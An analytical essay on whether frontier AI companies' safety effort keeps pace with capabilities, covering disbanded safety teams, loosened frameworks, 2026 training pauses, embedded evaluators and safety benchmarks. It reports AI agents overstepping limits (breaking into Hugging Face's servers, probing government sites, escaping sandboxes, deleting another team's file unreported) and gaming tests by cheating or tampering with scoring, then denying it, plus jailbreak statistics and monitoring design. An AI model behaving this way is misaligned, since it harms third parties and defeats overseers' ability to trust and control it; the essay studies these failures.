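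OpenAI presented the change as a way to spread safety work through the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. The company continued to publish alignment research. After ChatGPT's success it was short of chips everywhere, so it probably refused some requests from product teams too. But reserving a share of compute is only useful when compute is short. OpenAI had pledged a specific share and a deadline less than a year earlier, and it dropped the team more than three years before that deadline.

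A pledge of this kind would be easier to judge if the company stated the total on which the share is based, the period over which it will provide the compute, who can overrule a safety team's request, and how much compute the team used. The last figure matters because a company can reserve chips for a team that has too few engineers to run experiments on them, then give the idle chips to product teams.

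### When a company closes a safety team

OpenAI has dissolved other teams since. In October 2024 it closed its AGI Readiness group, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. In February 2026 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which had six or seven members. OpenAI had created the team in September 2024 to help employees and the public understand its mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist, and the others moved to different parts of the company. OpenAI described the change as ordinary reorganisation.

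Despite its name, the Mission Alignment team did not mainly do technical alignment research, so the field lost few or no experiments when it closed. Closing Superalignment broke up one of the largest groups working on the control of future models. A count of closed teams would not show this difference.

Reorganisation can help safety work. If ten researchers leave a separate safety team and join the groups that train models, they may find it easier to get their methods into the next product, but they may also spend most of their time on that product's deadlines. One could tell which had happened by checking a year later whether they still chose their own projects, how much compute they had, and whether they published on the same subjects. They may also lose the separate team's leader, who could object to a release on safety grounds, and have nobody senior to take on that role.

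### How Anthropic loosened its safety framework

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a frontier company, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they could be and set safeguards for each level. It also included a commitment that could be very expensive to keep. Anthropic said in its announcement that the policy would require it to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.

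Anthropic has since weakened the policy more than once. In May 2025 it narrowed the third level's security standard, which would no longer cover sophisticated insiders, such as employees with long-standing access to the systems that hold a model. About a week later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that level's safeguards. The standard still covered criminal hackers and many other attackers, and protecting a model from a company's own staff is very hard. But relaxing a requirement just before a product had to meet it invites the suspicion that Anthropic put the product ahead of security.

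The larger change came in February 2026 with version 3.0. Anthropic separated the measures it would take on its own from those it recommended for the whole industry, and no longer promised to stop training whenever its safeguards fell short. It would consider delaying development if it was leading the field and judged the risk of catastrophe significant. Its main reasons were that the science of testing had turned out to be too uncertain to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a careful developer that paused alone could leave the least careful ones to set the pace.

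In the new version, Anthropic replaced a promise to act with commitments to publish regular reports on its models' risks, with outside review in some cases, and a roadmap of safety goals. Arguably, this made Anthropic more honest without making it less safe, because a company under commercial pressure would have found a way to declare its safeguards sufficient under the old promise. But the revision also took away an explicit promise that employees could cite when they thought a release should wait.

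Competitors have similar exceptions. When OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It also removed political persuasion from the risks the framework tracks. Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Google DeepMind has noted in its own framework that its measures will protect society only if other developers adopt them too. If all three companies loosen their rules when a rival does, one reckless competitor could lead them all to weaken their safeguards.

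### What people who left in 2026 alleged

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several researchers publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic in one week of February 2026. Their complaints were quite different, though news coverage treated such exits as a single story.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, warned in his resignation letter of a world "in peril" from AI, bioweapons and several other crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and within the organisation, how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions, but he did not describe a particular decision in which Anthropic had sacrificed safety. Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI the same week, objected to the company putting advertisements in ChatGPT, because people tell it private things that advertisers could use to manipulate them. Her complaint was about commercial pressure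 rather than cuts to safety research.

Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, had worked not in safety but on the pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of building a model, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026). He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" by trying to build systems that improve themselves. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10%.

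Coxon's resignation is therefore evidence of how frightened people inside Anthropic are. He did not allege that Anthropic had deprived its safety teams of resources, and his resignation is not evidence that it had. Hubinger shared the fear but apparently drew the opposite conclusion, since he stayed.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said it fired them for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not describe what they had disclosed.

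Korbak gave a different account. He said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had explained further. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. They also feared that the company's messages about the firings had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

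Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a real confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. The dispute is weak evidence about motive until somebody publishes how OpenAI had treated staff who shared similar information for commercial reasons, and whether an independent reader of the messages thought they contained anything an evaluator shouldn't see. Whoever is right, a researcher who isn't sure what she may tell METR now has a strong reason to tell it less.

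### Why departures need a base rate

AI companies routinely lose staff. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in its 2025 *State of Talent Report* that 67% of the people OpenAI hired were still there two years later, compared with 80% at Anthropic. OpenAI's figure means that about 18% leave each year. If OpenAI has about 200 safety staff, as Olson counted, and they leave at that rate, around 36 will go in a typical year, or about one every ten days, even if nothing is wrong.

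Departure rates for safety staff are more useful when compared with those for other technical staff at the same company. If 30% of safety researchers leave in a year when 18% of other researchers do, the difference needs explaining. The number and experience of the safety researchers hired that year also matter.

A few public resignations should change someone's mind only a little about whether a company neglects safety. In an invented example, an observer puts the probability of neglect at 50%. The chance of at least three public resignations in a year is 90% if the company neglects safety, and still 60% if it doesn't, because the company is large and reporters cover it closely. After at least three resignations, the observer should raise the probability of neglect to 60% (0.9 divided by the sum of 0.9 and 0.6).

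A lack of public criticism from staff is also weak evidence that a company is handling safety well. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after Vox exposed it. Many staff also own shares whose value would fall if the public lost confidence in the company. Staff may therefore complain less often in public than in private. Resignations deserve the most weight when they include a specific claim that others can check, as Leike's did.

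### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's behaviour in the summer of 2026 is the best recent evidence on the other side. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. A model at that level could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

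Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It did not claim to have stopped all training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, summarised the news more broadly as a pause in frontier training and a shift of resources towards safety. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Altman said new models would still arrive soon and that the pause would affect later releases.

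OpenAI said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no figure. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold, waiting for more secure systems. The company moved safety and alignment work to those systems first.

In OpenAI's monitoring system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the model activity it covers. In a training run that spends 60% of its compute on having the model attempt tasks, monitoring would add about 12% to the run's total compute.

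This 20% has little in common with the 20% that OpenAI promised the Superalignment team. Spending on monitoring grows as the company runs more models, while the pledge covered a fixed supply of compute. Monitoring also applies a known safeguard and isn't research, so it should be counted separately in any safety budget. The monitoring does show that OpenAI will keep spending on safety when the danger is immediate enough.

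OpenAI had commercial reasons not to pause. Its revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, according to Liu. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, and some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed. The experiment on AI races suggested that players who fall behind take more risks, but OpenAI paused while behind in revenue, at least for a few weeks.

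Sceptics quoted by Liu pointed to managers' recent departures from OpenAI and suspected that safety could become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders could not easily tell a real safety pause from such an excuse, because OpenAI alone decided when its systems were secure enough to resume. An evaluator with access to the training records could have told them apart.

The timing also counts against OpenAI, because it strengthened its defences after its agents had broken into another company's servers. It acknowledged that it had not previously monitored every training run in which models used tools. The pause is good evidence that the company would give up research time to fix a proven danger, but the attack that led to it is as strong a sign that its earlier safeguards were inadequate.

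*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI halted training of its latest models again in September, hours after disclosing that agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites that summer. The company promised to resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and expected to have to pause again as other problems emerged. Two pauses in three months suggest either that the company had become more cautious or that its first repairs had not been enough. The incidents disclosed in September happened during the summer, however, so they may have occurred before those repairs were finished.

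### Releases that companies held back or hurried

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, before it had any products to sell, and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, as it explained in *Core views on AI safety*. That November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and took a lead with the public that it has kept. Nobody knows whether an early Claude would have been as popular, but the decision may have cost Anthropic a great deal.

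In April 2026 Anthropic also withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its cyber abilities, but gave selected organisations access so they could fix their software. This cost less than a full delay, because the selected organisations included large customers and the announcement was good publicity. Astra's delay seems to have been short as well, since Mowshowitz was already listing Astra in October as one reason for Anthropic's weak third quarter.

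The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to assess new models from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Both could be true, because automation speeds up existing tests but doesn't give people more time to think of new ones.

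A list of delayed releases compiled from company announcements will make companies look more cautious than they are. Companies announce the releases they hold back, but the public doesn't hear about the employee who argues for another month of testing and is overruled. A list compiled from leaks will have the opposite bias.

### Outside evaluators with inside access

Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like that of a company's own staff, could correct some of this bias. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have such access and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

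OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. OpenAI had thus started to keep its promise to let such monitors in. The three researchers it had fired the month before had urged it to do so, according to ABC News.

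These agreements cost the companies little money, but unlike a statement of principle, they expose the companies to embarrassment and leaks. Outside evaluators have already produced useful findings. METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack in August. Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote.

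The arrangements have limits. The companies admitted METR voluntarily and can end the agreement, whereas a bank examiner works for a government that can order a bank to change. Six people can't follow everything at a company with thousands of staff, and METR could not do the same at many companies, because those six are about a fifth of its technical staff in the 2025 count. Anthropic, a competitor of the company Goodfire is assessing, is also one of Goodfire's investors. If a company publishes the first unfavourable report with few redactions and changes its plans, the evaluators will have shown that they can influence what companies do.

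Embedded evaluators could also answer many questions that budgets and press releases leave open. Without revealing how any model works, they could report how much compute the safety teams requested and received, how long the company tested each model, and whether managers overruled a safety recommendation.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the easiest way to compare companies. The institute's staff gather evidence from company documents, news reports and a questionnaire. In the winter 2025 edition, they used 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, information sharing and preparation for existential risks. Independent experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged the grades.

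| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 | Average score (A = 4.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | D | 1.17 |
| Meta | D | 1.10 |

No company scored above a D on existential safety. These grades predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's pauses, so they are a better guide to how companies compared in 2025 than to how they compare now. In the institute's Summer 2026 survey, most companies still wouldn't say how many people were on their safety teams.

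The index mostly measures what companies publish, so a careful company that publishes little will score badly, while one with a good communications team can gain marks for documents it rarely follows. The experts' judgements are partly subjective, and a gap as small as the one between xAI and Meta means nothing. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for tighter limits on AI, which may influence its choice of indicators, although it publishes the evidence so that others can regrade the companies. Above all, the average combines measures that differ greatly in what they cost a company. A whistleblowing policy and a cancelled release can both raise a grade, though a lawyer can write the policy in a few days and cancelling the release could cost perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars.

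Google DeepMind has a detailed safety framework and publishes a lot of safety research, but it has been slow to document some releases. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public several weeks before it published a report on the model's safety. It called the release experimental. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking a commitment it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Google has other large businesses and depends less on AI sales than OpenAI or Anthropic, so it could withstand a delay more easily, and a hurried release is harder to excuse as a matter of survival.

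In February 2025, Meta published a framework promising to stop developing a model if it found a critical risk that it could not reduce. No case in which it has had to do so is publicly known. In 2023, Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI products. NPR reported in May 2025 that the company planned to let software make up to 90% of its privacy and social risk assessments for new features. Those assessments cover far more than AI models, so the plan is only indirect evidence of how Meta weighs AI safety against products, but product teams stood to gain from faster approval.

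xAI offers the clearest example of a company that put release first. It launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly for that. It published one the following month. Olson's count found only two or three safety staff there, and outside testing did not prevent the flood of sexualised images that Grok later produced. xAI was trying to catch up with larger rivals, as the race models would predict for a company that takes fewer precautions. But Meta was behind too and released fewer models in that period, so being behind does not by itself make a company hurry.

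## Whether safety results are keeping up with capabilities

Staff, money and pauses are signs of effort, but whether the effort is enough depends on its results. Comparing safety results with progress in capabilities is harder than comparing headcounts.

### Why there is no common scale

Capabilities fit fairly well on one scale, because a model that is good at mathematics is usually good at programming and science too. Safety scores aren't correlated in this way. A model may be among the best at refusing to help with weapons and among the worst at avoiding flattery. Averaging the two scores would require somebody to decide how much flattery is as bad as helping to make a weapon.

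Safety requirements also rise as models become more capable, so a score that is adequate one year can be inadequate the next. A 1% failure rate may be tolerable in a model that helps with homework but alarming in one that can break into a company's network.

Researchers can still count safety and capabilities work in the same unit, such as papers, and track the ratio over time. They can also compare the safety scores of equally capable models, which requires better data but comes closer to measuring results.

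### Safety's share of AI papers

About 3% of English-language AI research articles from 2019 to 2024 were about safety, based on counts by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET. ETO's latest figures don't include this share, so it is estimated here from American contributions. Authors at American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles, or 21% of the world total, which puts that total at about 56,000. They contributed to 261,681 articles on AI of every kind, or 14% of the world total, which puts that total at about 1.9 million.

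The table shows the five countries with the most safety articles. The shares are calculated from ETO's counts, and growth compares 2024 with 2019.

| Authors' country | Safety articles | All AI articles | Safety share | Growth, safety | Growth, all AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 261,681 | 4.5% | 66% | 35% |
| China | 6,772 | 459,932 | 1.5% | 365% | 119% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 66,723 | 3.9% | 139% | 43% |
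| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 77,219 | 3.2% | 119% | 48% |
| India | 2,327 | 186,797 | 1.2% | 1,481% | 212% |

Safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in all five. Its share roughly doubled in China and rose by about a quarter in the United States. These counts leave out articles published only in Chinese, so China's true share could be higher or lower.

An earlier edition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, put the worldwide share at about 2% for 2018 to 2023. The share has probably risen since, but not necessarily by half, because "about 2%" could mean anything up to 2.5% and ETO has since revised the database behind its counts (*Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*).

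ETO deliberately defines AI safety research broadly, as any research focused on making AI systems do what their makers intend, with few harmful side effects, in real use. The definition covers work on robustness to noisy data, explanations of a model's decisions, and racial bias in credit scoring. It excludes research agendas, most work on privacy, and much of the work on public policy.

To apply the definition to millions of articles, CSET staff first labelled a sample by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules, many of them based on keywords, and kept those that were right at least 74% of the time when they flagged an article. A classifier learned from the labels these rules produced. The keywords matter because researchers' vocabulary changes. A 2019 paper on stopping a program from exploiting a faulty score might never use the word "alignment", while a similar paper from 2024 probably would,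 so a keyword rule could find the second and miss the first. ETO also used the year of publication as a clue, which may have made the classifier more accurate but could also have produced some of the growth in the results.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which counts papers at the three largest machine learning conferences, uses a narrower definition of safety that excludes fairness, reliability and ordinary explanation methods. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with the last of that year's three conferences still to come. Over ETO's period, 2019 to 2024, it was 1.9% (585 of 31,566 papers). Estimates of safety's share of AI research can therefore be 1.9%, 3% or 8.3%, depending on the definition and years used.

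The conference papers are also concentrated in a few subjects. Of 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 are about interpretability and 457 about training models to behave well. Nine are about AI control, the subject Redwood Research works on, and three are about biological risk. Researchers publish much of their work on these two subjects elsewhere, but a rising number of conference papers still doesn't mean the field is growing where safeguards are weakest. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) similarly found that only 4% of company papers and 6% of academic ones dealt with problems that arise once people use a model, such as misinformation and errors in medical or financial settings.

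### How fast capabilities are rising

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from nearly 40 tests into a single score for each model, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It estimates each model's capability and each test's difficulty together. Models evaluated on several tests link an old test that every new model passes to a new one that few can pass, so models released years apart can be compared on the same scale.

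The scale is arbitrary. Globaia, which charts the index, explains that the scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that only differences between scores are meaningful. So a score of 174 doesn't mean a model is a third more capable than one that scores 130.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year. Going from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to GPT-5's takes 17 months at the faster rate and would take 40 months at the slower one.

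Progress has not slowed since Epoch fitted that trend. On that trend, the best score in early November 2026 would have been about 168, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). That is about five months ahead of the trend and around the top of the range where Epoch expected nine out of ten results to fall. However, this one model may be an outlier.

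High scores overstate how well models do some jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This offers safety researchers limited reassurance, because some dangerous tasks are plainly unlike office work. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Better safeguards at OpenAI or Anthropic can't stop someone from misusing a model like that on their own computers.

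### How often agents cheat

For a long time, most published data on how safely models behave came from the companies that made them. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan began publishing its own. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 tests. The company keeps the questions and tasks private so that they stay out of training data. The results come from running the models, whereas the Future of Life Institute's grades depend largely on what companies publish.

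*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 settings, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, meets a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting what it had done.

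| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best, and the seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. If nobody knew how to stop agents cheating, every company's models would presumably cheat at fairly similar rates. Some method or combination of methods evidently works, and other companies either don't know it or haven't put in the effort to apply it. This is what one would expect from Arrow's argument if the useful methods are training details that companies keep secret.

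The spread reflects more than effort. Google's Flash models are its faster, cheaper line, and a less capable agent may cheat because it can't finish the task honestly. Google's own results range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so which company made a model is a poor guide to how it will behave. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have trained their models on scenarios much like Gray Swan's, since the common ways of cheating are well known even if the test items are secret.

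Capability can't explain the difference between the two leaders, however. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 share the top spot on Epoch's index, but one cheated five times as often as the other. Anthropic could probably cut its rate further with methods that already exist somewhere, but the comparison doesn't show how hard it would be to get well below 0.8%.

Small acts of cheating matter partly because they may lead to worse behavior. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic research published in August found that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

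Other tests are less encouraging. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five frontier models on cyber tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most didn't admit it when asked. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* points out that cheating also undermines measurements of capability, since a model may seem to have solved a hard problem when it has only found a way round it. Some of the rise in capability scores could therefore come from undetected cheating.

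### What the *Safetywashing* study found

A model may cheat less because of safety research or simply because it is more capable. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study by Richard Ren and colleagues, aimed to separate these two causes for the safety tests in use at the time.

Ren and colleagues collected dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They combined each model's results into one capability score, weighting the tests to best capture the differences among the models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

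Five invented models are enough to see how this works.

| Model | Rank in capability | Rank on safety test A | Rank on safety test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| W | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| X | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Y | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Correlation with capability | | 0.9 | −0.3 |

A company can expect a better result on test A from training a larger model, even if it does no safety research. It can't expect model size alone to improve the result on test B, so an improvement there is more likely to come from deliberate work.

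Many popular safety tests were like test A. Scores on tests of moral knowledge and of resistance to common misconceptions rose closely with capability, while scores on tests of bias and of the tendency to agree with users didn't. On tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored worse on safety because they knew more. Sometimes the result depended on the formula used. For example, there are several ways to measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and scores from one common formula tracked capability closely while scores from another hardly did.

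An improvement in a safety score that correlates highly with capabilities still has value, because a model that repeats fewer misconceptions misleads fewer people. But it isn't evidence that safety research is catching up, because capabilities research produced the gain.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 frontier models on multi-step tasks that could be completed by taking shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the grading program. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* suggests that training suppresses cheating only when the model can find an honest solution. If so, a more capable model will look more honest on any fixed set of tasks, because it can solve more of them without cheating, even if its behaviour on tasks at the limit of its ability has not changed.

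Some protection takes little effort, though. Simple changes that made the test environment harder to exploit cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, from about 6.5% of attempts to under 1% (a relative drop of 87.7%). The models completed as many tasks as before. In 72% of cheating cases, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale, so a reader would have had a good chance of noticing.

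### How a score can improve while the risk does not

A hypothetical test of 90 easy tasks and 10 hard ones shows how Thaman's finding could affect a published score. The old model cheats on 10% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones, for an overall rate of 13%. Its successor almost never cheats on easy tasks, so its overall rate is lower even though it cheats more on hard ones.

| | Old model | New model |
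|---|---|---|
| Cheating on easy tasks | 10% | 1% |
| Cheating on hard tasks | 40% | 60% |
| Published score (90% easy tasks) | 13% | 6.9% |
| Rate in use, if customers set 10% hard tasks for the old model and 50% for the new one | 13% | 30.5% |

The published cheating rate has almost halved, and the company can truthfully announce this. But people give a better model harder tasks, so in actual use the new model cheats more than twice as often as the old one. People are also least able to check the answers to hard tasks. Testers could detect this increase by publishing separate results for each level of difficulty and adding harder tasks as models improve.

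Tests of safeguards against misuse can also mislead by overstating how much better one model resists a persistent attacker than another. In Gray Swan's tests, attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeed 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against the first model (1 − 0.986<sup>50</sup>) and a 95% chance against the second. The fourfold difference in scores becomes less than a twofold difference in the attacker's chance of success.

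Real attempts aren't independent, because some attackers are more skilled and a trick that works once often works again. In Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get round models' safeguards. Only 1,179 of them succeeded, but they did so 157,308 times in total, or about 133 times each. Most attackers therefore succeed less often than the average rate of 2.8%, while the few who matter most succeed more often. The success rate of a single attempt also doesn't account for the fact that companies can ban accounts that keep trying.

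### The incidents of 2026

Real incidents are a check on test scores. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and in October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Morris's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* describes tests in which models from Meta and Moonshot AI also got past their intended limits and reached real systems.

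Such tests often run with a model's safeguards off, so the incidents are weak evidence about the products customers use but much stronger evidence about containment. A company that removes a model's safeguards has to rely on containment, and it failed at several companies in the same year, so their protections were inadequate even for use by their own staff.

Some of these failures came from not using known methods. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases in which agents overstepped their instructions or deceived people, includes 25 that involved both. In five of these, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if somebody had used it. Detection has so far been manageable, but too little effort has gone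 into it. Routine monitoring may no longer be enough once agents learn to interfere with their monitors.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February before most of these incidents, judged that safeguards were improving but remained unreliable. Attackers found it harder to get harmful answers but could still do so by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. The report also warned that testing before release had become harder because models could more often tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. It favoured using several safeguards at once because no single one was dependable.

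Layers of protection help most when they fail for different reasons. Two safeguards that each stop 95% of attacks together let through 0.25% if their failures are unrelated. If the same attacks get past both, they let through 5%, the same as one alone. Companies that advertise several layers should therefore report how often an attack that gets past one also gets past the next.

### Better detection and wider use

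A defender of the companies could fairly say that part of the rise in reported incidents comes from people using agents more and looking harder for trouble. The number of reported incidents equals the number of tasks multiplied by the rate of incidents per task, the share of incidents noticed and the share of those reported. If use grew fivefold and the share noticed rose from 20% to 50%, reports would rise 12.5 times with no change in how agents behave. A tenfold rise in reports would then mean that the underlying rate had fallen by a fifth. Penalising companies for high counts would also encourage them to look less carefully.

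Public collections of complaints are particularly open to this objection. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents from sites popular with programmers. An AI system sorted them and rated 79% as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. The total would change if the collectors published the reports they gathered from X, or if programmers lost interest in reporting problems. The share of severe cases is somewhat more useful because growth in use should affect mild and severe cases alike, but people may stop posting about minor faults once they get used to them.

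Wider use can explain why there are more small accidents, but not why a leading company had no working barrier between an experimental model and another firm's servers, as the break-in at Hugging Face revealed. One such case is enough to show that a needed safeguard was missing. Better detection deserves credit for finding the break-in, but it didn't find it early enough to limit the damage.

Repeating the same test on successive models avoids the problem, because the amount of use and the quality of detection can be held constant. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) did this before the model's release. The institute asked models to complete a cyber evaluation in a fully simulated world and recorded whether they attacked targets outside the evaluation. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than its OpenAI predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI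 had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, so the result shows what the model attempts, not how much harm would follow. Harm could stay constant even as the models' behavior worsens, as long as the filters improve at least as quickly.

Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of any model in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI may have fixed the problem, or it may have taught its models not to take shortcuts on everyday tasks without changing their behaviour in cyber tests much. Running the newer model through AISI's simulations, with the filters off and then on, would help show which explanation is right.

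## Automating safety research or slowing capabilities

Money can add safety researchers only as fast as experienced people become available to lead them. Two proposals could get around that limit. One is to automate safety research by having AI systems do much of the work of human researchers. The other is to slow capabilities research to give safety researchers more time.

### What AI researchers have achieved

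The best recent experiments come from Anthropic, which also sells the models that did the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on a small version of the problem of how people could supervise future AI systems smarter than themselves. In this version, a weak language model stands in for the human and trains a stronger one. A training method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if the strong model does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers.

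Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents worked for five days (800 agent-hours in total), shared their findings on a forum and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The gains shrank as the tests moved closer to real use. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, neither of which the agents had worked on. The second-best method made the programming results worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system, they found no clear improvement. They suspected they had applied it too crudely, but they had tested only one idea.

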